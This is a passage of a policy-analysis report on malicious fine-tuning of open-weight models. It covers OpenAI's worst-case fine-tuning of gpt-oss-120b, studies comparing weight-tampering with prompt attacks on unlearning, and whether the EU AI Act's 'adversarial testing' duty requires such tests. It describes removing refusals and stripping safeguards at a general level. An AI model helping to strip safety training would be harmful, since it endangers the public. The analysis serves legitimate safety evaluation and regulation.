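The only dramatic change was on Gryphon Free Response. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Removing refusals is cheap and the released model could already use a browser, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably have got much of the same effect.

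Published accounts differ slightly on the Tacit Knowledge test results. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3, OpenAI ranks o3 first, and Zhang reports gpt-oss-120b as 1.2 points behind. The difference may arise because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model, while OpenAI's model card used the released one. Some of the tests have margins of error several points wide, so a gap this small is weak evidence that either model is better.

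SecureBio also ran four automated tests of its own, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology experiments that have gone wrong, and knowledge that few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528, an open-weight model from DeepSeek that SecureBio tested with a browser. In wider testing, which included human testers trying to get harmful help from the fine-tuned model, SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

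None of these tests took place in a laboratory. Epoch AI found that automatically graded questions made up about half of the biology evaluations in OpenAI's model cards. Such questions can show that a model can explain why a cell culture died, but not whether a novice could keep one alive with the model's help.

### Raising the model's ability in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. The team kept the professional-level challenges out of the training data and used them for the final test. It also blocked websites that contained solutions. The model got 12 attempts at each challenge and passed if any succeeded.

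After fine-tuning, the model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's, according to OpenAI. The team also tested models on five "cyber ranges", imitation networks where a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain why removing refusals and adding browsing, which had both helped in biology, did not help in cybersecurity. The original model never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model did not try to use its browser 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, all general weaknesses that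 OpenAI had already spent a great deal of training on.

The team then tried other methods, including training the model to imitate successful solutions by a stronger one and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising, and the team estimated how far they could go by fitting this curve to the results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

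Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α reflects how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the formula is the usual one for independent attempts. If α is smaller, each retry adds less, because a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Defenders of a live network would probably notice an intruder well before the 367th attempt, but somebody searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could keep trying.

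### The threshold and METR's review

The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on nearly every test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. The margin may have been thin in biology, since OpenAI was already treating another of its closed products, ChatGPT agent, as High in that field.

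Three outside reviewers commented on the method before the release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) published an account of its review, which was limited in several ways. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The materials METR first received included a draft with preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account, and METR removed a comparison between the final paper and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

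METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had beaten the expert score on the other three biology evaluations and a model's classification might therefore depend on this one. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also created the training examples with deliberately flawed protocols and added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from unpublished procedures that could not have been in a model's training data.

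OpenAI also made the results easier to interpret. It stated its assumptions about the attacker's computing power, expertise and data, added graphs showing how performance changed with more attempts, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

OpenAI only partly met METR's remaining urgent request, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It said it made the decision holistically, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. An outsider could therefore repeat most of the experiment but could not check OpenAI's decision.

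The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 among those, while METR's table lists eight, presumably because METR counted the request for criteria as only partly met. OpenAI turned down some urgent suggestions, including one to apply the best-of-several method to every evaluation, from which it expected little gain. METR also notes that the review did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and then publish the new weights, which would give later users a better starting point than OpenAI's attacker had.

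### Whether the marginal risk was small

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with the open-weight models R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was within the margin of error of all three on Gryphon Free Response, about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. It was clearly better than the other models only on TroubleshootingBench, where the version without fine-tuning was clearly better than them too. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

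The study compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with rival models as released, which if anything exaggerated its lead. An attacker could fine-tune the rivals too, so the lead that matters is the one over rivals given the same treatment. That lead can be no larger than the one measured, because a competent attacker would keep a fine-tuned rival only if it did better than the original. The missing experiments therefore support the claim that gpt-oss-120b added little risk. However, they also mean that nobody knew how dangerous the existing models were once fine-tuned, so the total risk remained unknown.

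That argument covers only test scores, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of fine-tuning and use could affect marginal risk. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2's trillion parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. If two models score equally well, more people can misuse the one that needs much less hardware.

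The result also depended on which models were available for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI's tests were under way, too late for SecureBio to include them. If OpenAI had released its model a little earlier, the main comparison would have been with R1-0528, which OpenAI's model beat by 3 to 5 points in SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add only a little and still take open-weight models to High, so they recommend judging absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

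By late 2026 the comparison was badly out of date. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. Closed models have also improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of about 54 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which human experts average 22 per cent. The gpt-oss study used only the questions without images, so its scores are not directly comparable. A developer testing a new open-weight model would need to compare it with newer models, and the finding about gpt-oss-120b does not indicate the marginal risk of a model as large as Kimi K3.

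### Why the result is a lower bound

Suppose c(a) is the score a model reaches after attack a. The worst case for a given budget is the highest c(a) among all the attacks that the budget allows. A tester can try only some of them, so

highest c(a) among attacks tried ≤ highest c(a) among attacks possible

The test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the fine-tuned model exceeds the danger threshold, allowing for measurement error, at least one attack can make the model dangerous. If it stays below, a better attack might still push it over. OpenAI's biology and capture-the-flag results are both lower bounds. OpenAI calls the capture-the-flag scores likely "lower bounds", but elsewhere in the same document it describes the biology tests as designed to show the model's "upper-bound capabilities".

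Wallace and colleagues list several things they did not try or tried only in a simple form. Their training data was fairly small and patchy, with good coverage of cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. More elaborate software could split a task among several copies of the model or combine it with other models. An attacker could also resume the model's original training on text that OpenAI had filtered out. The team found some evidence that this would not bring quick gains, since o4-mini was pre-trained on about twice as much biology and did no better on biology tests.

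How much this matters depends partly on whether more effort was still improving the results. In cybersecurity, several different methods reached about the same level. In biology, having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. These results make a large improvement from more effort with the same methods less likely, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

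OpenAI's training software and staff are also better than almost any attacker's, so a typical attacker would probably do worse than the test did. This doesn't make up for the attacks that OpenAI missed, because a single unusually good attacker could post a retrained model for others to download. Attacks also improve after the release, while the published weights stay the same. OpenAI used o3 to create some of its training data in 2025, and an attacker today could use a much stronger model.

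A developer can allow for this by requiring the fine-tuned model to stay well below the threshold. Nobody has established how wide the margin should be. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### What fine-tuning reveals about attacks through prompts

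Tests that use only prompts also give only lower bounds, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe and nobody can check them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that fine-tuning can help reveal weaknesses that a search through prompts would miss, even in a model whose weights will stay private. They compare this to the way engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load.

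In one study, researchers applied eight methods meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology. They saved versions at different stages and added one model that other researchers had published, which gave them 65 models to attack. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity. The researchers measured each attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on the biology questions from WMDP.

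On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of harmful fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack, which it kept hidden from the authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The difference could be very large. The most successful forgetting method cut the model's score from 70 to 26 per cent. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28 per cent, so a tester who stopped there would have thought the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the weights or internal activity raised it to 66 per cent.

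Che and colleagues also found that models easily compromised by some milder kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. When they used attack results to predict a model's worst performance against prompts, adding the tampering results modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. A plausible explanation is that the forgetting methods suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. A clever prompt can sometimes recover suppressed knowledge, but a few steps of training do so more reliably.

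All of these models came from a single 8-billion-parameter original, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The team repeated the experiment with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether those more vulnerable to one were also more vulnerable to the other. Prompts can work better than fine-tuning against models with defences built to resist fine-tuning, as Kuo and colleagues' attacks on SEAM showed, so fine-tuning has to supplement prompt attacks, not replace them.

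### Keeping the retrained model secure

Someone who stole the retrained weights after a test like OpenAI's would get the results of training that cost up to seven figures without paying for it. If the model had passed the danger threshold, the theft would cause the harm the test was meant to prevent, even if the developer decided not to release the original. OpenAI kept its retrained versions of gpt-oss-120b private. Wallace and colleagues also described their training only in general terms, and judged that the value of openness outweighed the help it might give an attacker.

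Outside review makes security harder, because reviewers need some access to the dangerous version. A developer can let them question it through an interface that the developer controls, or show them transcripts, as OpenAI did for METR with the retrained o4-mini. Deleting the fine-tuned weights after the test removes the risk of theft, but the developer would then have to repeat the fine-tuning if it wanted to run a better biology test on the same model a year later.

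## What does the wording of the AI Act require?

The AI Act requires providers of open-weight models with systemic risk to take the risk of malicious fine-tuning into account. It is less clear whether they must also perform such fine-tuning as a test, because that depends on what "adversarial testing" means, and the Act does not define the term.

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct and document "adversarial testing of the model" "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

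On a narrow reading, testers need only attack the model as the provider places it on the market, and only through its inputs. They might write prompts to get round its refusals, as chatbot red teams often do. On a broad reading, the test must cover any attack that the release makes foreseeable, including changes to the weights.

### How EU courts interpret an undefined term

When EU legislation leaves a term undefined, the Court of Justice starts from its usual meaning in everyday language, then considers the context and purpose of the rules, as it has explained in many judgments, including *Merck* (1983) and *easyCar* (2005). Context includes the neighbouring articles, the annexes and the recitals, which are numbered explanations at the start of a law. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital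 Omnibus on AI* notes. A recital can therefore help a court choose between two meanings that the words allow, but it cannot create a duty that the article does not contain.

The principle of legal certainty limits how broadly a court can interpret the AI Act. A rule that exposes people to penalties must be clear enough for them to work out in advance what they have to do. General wording can be clear enough, especially when the rule applies to large companies that can take legal advice, but a court cannot interpret it to cover something those companies had no reason to expect.

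### The words of Article 55(1)(a)

The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing, so running only ordinary benchmarks is not enough. The Act defines neither term, though *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which lists what providers must document, mentions evaluation criteria, metrics and a method for identifying limitations. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft law's rules for high-risk systems, defines "testing" as activities that help to discover and evaluate the properties of an item. How easily someone can remove a model's safeguards is such a property.

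"State of the art" describes the protocols and tools, so the duty can change without an amendment to the Act as testing methods improve. Whether malicious fine-tuning is now one of those methods depends on testing practice and can't be settled from the text alone. If the word "standardised" excluded one-off training experiments like OpenAI's, as a provider might argue, it would also exclude much of the testing that the narrow reading requires, because skilled red-teamers improvise too.

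"Adversarial testing" ordinarily means testing from an adversary's position, and an adversary who has the weights can change them. Some researchers already use the term for more than prompting. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024) uses it as another name for adversarial machine learning, including attempts to "poison" a system as well as attack it directly. The law firm CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* presents Article 55 and Annex XI as the Act's rules on red teaming. That would favour the narrow reading only if red teaming meant prompting alone. Annex XI also refers to "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", which makes red teaming an example of adversarial testing rather than its definition.

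Elsewhere, the Act covers attacks other than deceptive inputs. Article 15(5), quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to guard, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and of pre-trained components. This only modestly supports the broad reading, because Article 15 concerns the cybersecurity of high-risk systems and the attacks it lists do not expressly include retraining a finished model.

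The phrase "of the model" best supports the narrow reading. The provider places one set of weights on the market, and fine-tuning produces a different set. On this reading, testing the second set does not test the first. But a crash test also changes the car, and it is still a test of the car. Testers can likewise learn something about the original model from what it becomes after an hour of retraining.

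The European Commission's guidance also weakens the narrow argument. Under that guidance, any later development of a model by the same provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model. This would seem to include a version that the provider retrains for a test. However, the Commission adopted this approach to tell providers when an updated release counts as a new model, not to define the scope of testing, so it supports the broad reading only indirectly. It also does not cover copies that outsiders modify.

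The strongest textual support for the broad reading is the phrase "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", which states the purpose of the test. OpenAI's biology tests on gpt-oss-120b showed that refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A tester who recorded only the refusals would not identify the risk that remains once someone removes them.

After release, a provider largely cannot mitigate what strangers do with downloaded weights, and a defender of the narrow reading might raise this as an objection. But the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", when the provider can still filter the training data and retrain the model, or keep the weights private. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a protein-generating model, describes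 restricting access as a typical way to mitigate the risk that a release will make bioweapons easier to develop.

### What the definition of systemic risk adds

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on such things as public health and security. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning beyond the original provider to the businesses and people who build on the model.

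The word "foreseeable" describes the effects that make a risk systemic, not the methods of testing, so it determines what the test has to look for. People have cheaply removed refusals from open-weight models, and copies without refusals are available on mainstream repositories, so a provider could hardly call the same change to its own model unforeseeable. It would still have to work out whether the resulting harm was serious enough to be systemic.

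The definition also ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and refusal training leaves most of them in place. By the same logic, the Commission says that a provider's safety measures generally do not change a model's classification, because they mitigate a systemic risk that the model still presents. To contest the classification, the provider has to show that the model poses no systemic risk even without those measures.

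*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues instead that a model with advanced capabilities should fall into the class only if it actually exhibits systemic risk, and that near-perfect guardrails might keep it from doing so. This argument does not help providers of open-weight models much, because no published defence reliably stops someone with the weights from removing the safeguards. A provider who wanted to rely on near-perfect guardrails would first have to show that they withstand such attempts.

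Article 55 does not use the Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which would have supported the broad reading. Article 3(13) defines the term as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, and *Regulating AI Agents* describes how the risk management rules for high-risk systems rely on it. A supporter of the narrow reading could treat its omission from Article 55 as deliberate, but a simpler explanation is that general-purpose models have no single intended purpose to depart from. Article 3(65) covers foreseeable effects in any case.

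### What the recitals and Annex XI add

Recital 110 comes closest to mentioning malicious fine-tuning. It lists how a provider releases and distributes a model, and the potential to remove the model's guardrails, among the factors that influence systemic risk. This supports the broad reading fairly directly. Article 55 requires testing aimed at identifying systemic risks, and a test that ignores the potential to remove guardrails may miss some of those risks.

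Still, the recital explains systemic risk but does not prescribe a test. It can show that removable safeguards matter without showing that the provider has to remove them during testing. It also suggests that the required test could depend on how the provider releases the model. Attacks on the inputs may be enough if customers can only send prompts through an interface, but the same wording could require more if the provider publishes the weights.

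Recital 114 can be read to support either side on whether testing must include malicious fine-tuning. It emphasizes testing before a model is first placed on the market, which fits the idea that the provider checks a finished product once. But it also calls for measures throughout the model's life and cooperation along the value chain, and it covers a model "regardless of whether it is provided as a standalone model" or as part of a system. Even on the narrow reading, where the provider only has to test the model as released, a test that relied on the provider's filters and account checks would not properly represent a downloaded model, which comes without them.

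Recital 115 mentions "circumvention of safety measures" alongside leaked and stolen models. The full text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, makes clear that this passage concerns cybersecurity, a separate duty under Article 55(1)(d), so it does not define adversarial testing. It does show that lawmakers thought attackers might obtain a model or get round its safeguards. Someone who downloads published weights can do the same things with them as a thief who steals private ones, so it would be odd if only the thief mattered. However, the Act permits providers to publish weights, and the recital, which lists securing weights as one way to protect a model, was evidently written mainly with closed models in mind.

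The best contextual evidence for the narrow reading is in Annex XI, which requires providers to describe, where applicable, the measures they put in place for "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming), model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning appears here as a kind of adaptation, separate from testing. If the drafters had thought of it as a form of attack, they might have listed it with red teaming.

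This part of the list more naturally refers to what developers do to improve their own models, since "alignment", which comes just before fine-tuning, means training a model to behave as its developer intends. Developers can use fine-tuning both to improve a model and to test it by attacking it. An annex about documentation is also a weak basis for restricting the methods of a test that the article itself describes in open terms.

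A further recital, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, says that the computation used to train a model includes fine-tuning meant to enhance its capabilities "prior to deployment". This shows that the drafters knew fine-tuning could make a model more capable. They counted only what happens before deployment, but they were measuring the model's size to classify it, not deciding which attacks to test.

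### What the 2026 amendment suggests

The legislature addressed modified AI more explicitly when it amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the marketing of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. For systems with another intended purpose, the ban applies only if they lack adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". Recital 12 of the amending law applies a similar limit to foreseeable ways of getting around a provider's safeguards.

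Article 55 does not exclude significant modifications from the testing duty. Lawmakers included that exclusion in the new rule but left the testing duty unchanged when they amended the Act, which slightly favours the broad reading. However, the new rule makes some products illegal, and lawmakers may want to limit a ban more carefully than a duty to look for risks. A provider could also argue from the amendment that lawmakers thought it unfair to hold developers responsible for what others do to their systems.

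Even if a court applied the limit to Article 55, it would have to decide what makes a modification significant. Removing refusals takes little training but changes which requests the model will answer. The seven-figure training effort that OpenAI imagined would be much harder to call minor.

### Considering the attack and carrying it out

Article 55(1)(b) separately requires providers to work out what systemic risks their models could pose in the Union and where those risks come from, and to mitigate them. It covers risks that arise when a provider develops a model or places it on the market, and when people use it. Publishing the weights can be a way of placing a model on the market, and it may lead to harmful use of copies whose safeguards have been removed by fine-tuning. The provider therefore has to consider malicious fine-tuning whichever reading of "adversarial testing" is right. *The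 Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* likewise treats Article 55 as a duty to deal with risks that may come from a model's release.

A provider therefore cannot assume in its risk assessment that an open-weight model will keep refusing harmful requests. Doing so would probably breach Article 55(1)(b), even if the provider's prompt-based testing fully satisfied Article 55(1)(a).

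The provider does not necessarily have to carry out the fine-tuning. Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that point (b) already covers the risk, so point (a) need not be read more broadly to include it. A provider could assess the risk from published results on similar models, or by testing a version saved before refusal training. It could also assume that attackers will remove every safeguard and decide on that basis whether to publish the weights.

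The argument for requiring fine-tuning is that these substitutes may not identify the risk well enough. A version without refusals shows what the model already knows, but not how much it could learn from an attacker's data. Results from another model may not carry over, particularly to a much larger one. If a model already scores close to a dangerous level, fine-tuning it may be the only good way for the provider to find out whether an attacker could push it past that level. For a model far below that level, the test might add very little. OpenAI made this kind of judgment when it chose not to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for AI self-improvement.

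The broad reading is therefore more convincing if it means that providers must choose tests that suit the model and its release, rather than that they must all run the same experiment. Such a duty would still require malicious fine-tuning in some cases. Article 55(1)(a) requires "conducting" adversarial tests, and estimating a test's result does not count as conducting it. The provider can hire someone else to run the tests, since recital 114 allows independent external testing, but it remains responsible for having them done.

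The wording also gives more support for requiring some kinds of malicious fine-tuning than others. Removing a model's refusals reveals capabilities that are already in the weights, and the definition of systemic risk is about those capabilities. Training the model on new biological data adds something the provider did not supply. A court could reasonably require the provider to test the effects of removing refusals but hesitate to require a costly attempt to teach the model new skills. The distinction is not clear-cut, because an attacker who adds new skills to an advanced model still benefits from the capabilities its provider gave it. But even a court that accepted the broad reading would still have to decide how much training the tester must do.

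### Guidance, commentary and fines

No court is known to have ruled on what adversarial testing includes, which is unsurprising because the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026. In its published answers on the Act, the Commission restates Article 55(1)(a) almost word for word without defining the term. It confirms there that it may issue guidance on how the Act applies, but its guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

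The Code of Practice cannot settle whether malicious fine-tuning is required either, because the legal duty to test comes from Article 55. Recital 41 of the amending law describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they do not give providers a presumption of conformity.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (April 2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The commentary aims to give the best arguments on each side, and its contributors say when they favour one.

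If a dispute reached court, the Commission would have some leeway on the technical questions. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) cites a line of judgments going back to *TU München* in 1991, in which the Court held that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" when it makes complex technical evaluations. That could help the Commission defend a finding that a provider's tests were too weak to identify a risk. It would help less with the meaning of "adversarial testing", which is a question of law.

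A provider fined for failing to run a malicious fine-tuning test could also rely on legal certainty. It could argue that Article 55 never mentions fine-tuning or specifies an attacker's budget, that many people understand adversarial testing as red teaming, and that no official guidance told it to do more. The Commission would answer that the article states the purpose of the test and that recital 110 mentions removable guardrails, so a specialised company had fair warning. A court might accept the Commission's interpretation for future cases but be reluctant to uphold a large fine for past conduct. The provider would have a much weaker excuse under Article 55(1)(b) if its risk assessment had entirely ignored copies with their guardrails removed.

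## Is a maliciously fine-tuned copy still the provider's model?

A provider can also object that a maliciously fine-tuned copy is somebody else's model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so whoever does it has arguably made a new model and should be the one to test it. Recital 97 of the AI Act gives this some support, since it accepts that fine-tuning may turn existing models into "new models". If the objection is right, a duty to test malicious fine-tuning would make Moonshot responsible for a model that someone else might later build from Kimi K3.

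The EU AI Act has a rule about who counts as the provider of a modified AI system, meaning a finished product built around a model. Someone whose changes make a system high-risk may become its new provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank study. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law-firm briefing, points out that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible for a modified model or how large a change makes a model new.

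### The Commission's rule for modified models

The European Commission tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all the provider's later work on the model, before and after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers keep compressing, merging and retraining their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The provider has to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the lifecycle, including while people are using the model.

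When an outsider changes the model, however, the Commission treats this downstream modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 if it is not.

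A modifier who crosses the line has to document only the change and the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but adversarial testing has to be done on a whole model, so in practice the modifier would have to test the modified model. The original provider keeps its own duties, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both may need to comply.

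The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines. The April 2025 draft also applied the one-third test to a provider's own updates, but the final text dropped this, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). There is no sign of a revision since. The official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown (2026) reports new Commission guidelines, but these are on transparency, along with a draft on high-risk systems.

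According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has also said, in published answers to frequently asked questions, that obligations may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the result. CADE's summary mentions no new threshold.

### How much computation an attack takes

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, and its training took exactly 10^25 operations. The line for a modifier is then

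10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

An attacker fine-tunes it on one billion tokens. By the rule of six, this takes

6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^9 tokens = 6 × 10^20

That is roughly 5,500 times below the threshold, even with a billion tokens of training. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million. Counting all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters, instead of only the active ones, would still leave the attack about 200 times below the threshold. Some ways of removing refusals, such as editing the weights directly, need no training run.

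A richer attacker gets closer. For this case the guidelines offer a second formula, which multiplies the number of processors by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Assume that the attacker spends $1 million on NVIDIA H100 processors at $2 an hour, and that they reach 40 per cent of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The money buys 500,000 hours, or 1.8 billion seconds, so the total is

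1.8 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^23

This is about a fifth of the threshold. On these assumptions, the attacker would cross it after spending about $4.7 million. Failed experiments would not count toward it, because the guidelines exclude computation that gives the developers information but adds nothing to the model.

The Commission set the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of the original model's training compute, so it is much lower for smaller models. A third of the processor time used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is 700,000 hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined, who had a seven-figure budget, could therefore become a provider under the guidelines. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the attacker would need about $47 million.

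### Copies that nobody has to assess

In most cases, therefore, someone who strips a model's safeguards does not become a new provider. The Commission did not design the criterion with attackers in mind. It expects few modifications of any kind to meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

A criminal who crossed the threshold would be unlikely to notify the Commission. Many attackers would not count as providers in any case, because a provider has to place the model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who keeps a stripped copy on a private machine does not supply it to anyone, and a hobbyist who posts one anonymously may not be acting commercially. Lowering the threshold would not bring either of them under the Act.

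The original developer is not automatically the provider of a modified copy just because the modifier isn't. The lifecycle in the guidelines covers only work by the provider or on its behalf, so it does not clearly include a third party's changes, however small. The one-third rule determines when a modifier becomes a provider, but it does not assign every copy below that threshold to the original provider. The law could leave some of those copies without a responsible party.

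Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give an example of such a gap, in which an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the Act puts duties only on original providers, nobody would have to evaluate the resulting chatbot. The organisation would have no duties under Article 55. The original provider did not do the fine-tuning and often will not know about it, and in Hacker and Holweg's view it has no duties for the result either. The Act's rules for professional users of high-risk systems do not apply, because a chatbot is not a high-risk system even if it mostly produces hate speech.

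### Making the modifier responsible

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, would close the gap by treating more modifiers as providers. Writing about the April 2025 draft, they accept its one-third threshold but would add a "consequence scan", a structured look at whom a modification could harm and how badly. If the scan finds a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little computation the change took. They say removing refusals by changing the weights would typically qualify.

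Hacker and Holweg's main reason is that the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to danger. They cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning made models misbehave in unexpected ways. The ease with which ten examples can undo a commercial model's safety training also supports their view. Their legal basis is less secure, because it relies on an analogy with the rule for modified high-risk systems, read together with recital 109, and they concede that only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. An analogy is a weak basis for a fine that can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

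The Commission may not need the analogy. Under its guidelines, computation is only an indicator of whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. A copy that answers every question about pathogens, where the original refused, could count as significantly changed. The Commission's published answers suggest otherwise, because they describe the one-third threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

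The Commission argues that its high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive burden. This argument has some merit, because a small company can check a compute figure before it starts work, whereas two careful people could scan the same training data and disagree about the risk. Hacker and Holweg themselves reject a stricter rule that would require thorough testing of every fine-tuned model, because it would demand too much of firms without the staff. They also propose lighter duties than a full provider's for those who make substantial changes.

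Hacker and Holweg have the better argument about stripped copies in particular, since a person who deliberately removes a model's refusals hardly needs a scan to know that the risk has gone up. Their rule would cover a company that sells access to an "uncensored" model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also considers placing duties directly on modifiers, because those who compromise safety features can make the rules for original developers ineffective. But someone who strips a model to commit a crime won't run a safety test, whatever duties modifiers have.

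### What the original provider has to foresee

The original provider can test its model by maliciously fine-tuning it, and its duty to do so does not depend on who is responsible for a copy that someone else fine-tunes. Article 55 concerns the model that the provider releases. By fine-tuning that model in a test, the provider learns about it, as a carmaker learns about a car from a crash test, and does not become responsible for what others do with their copies.

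If a changed model is a new model, Moonshot may have no duty to track down and evaluate each stripped copy. But that would not justify ignoring, before release, the near certainty that people would make such copies.

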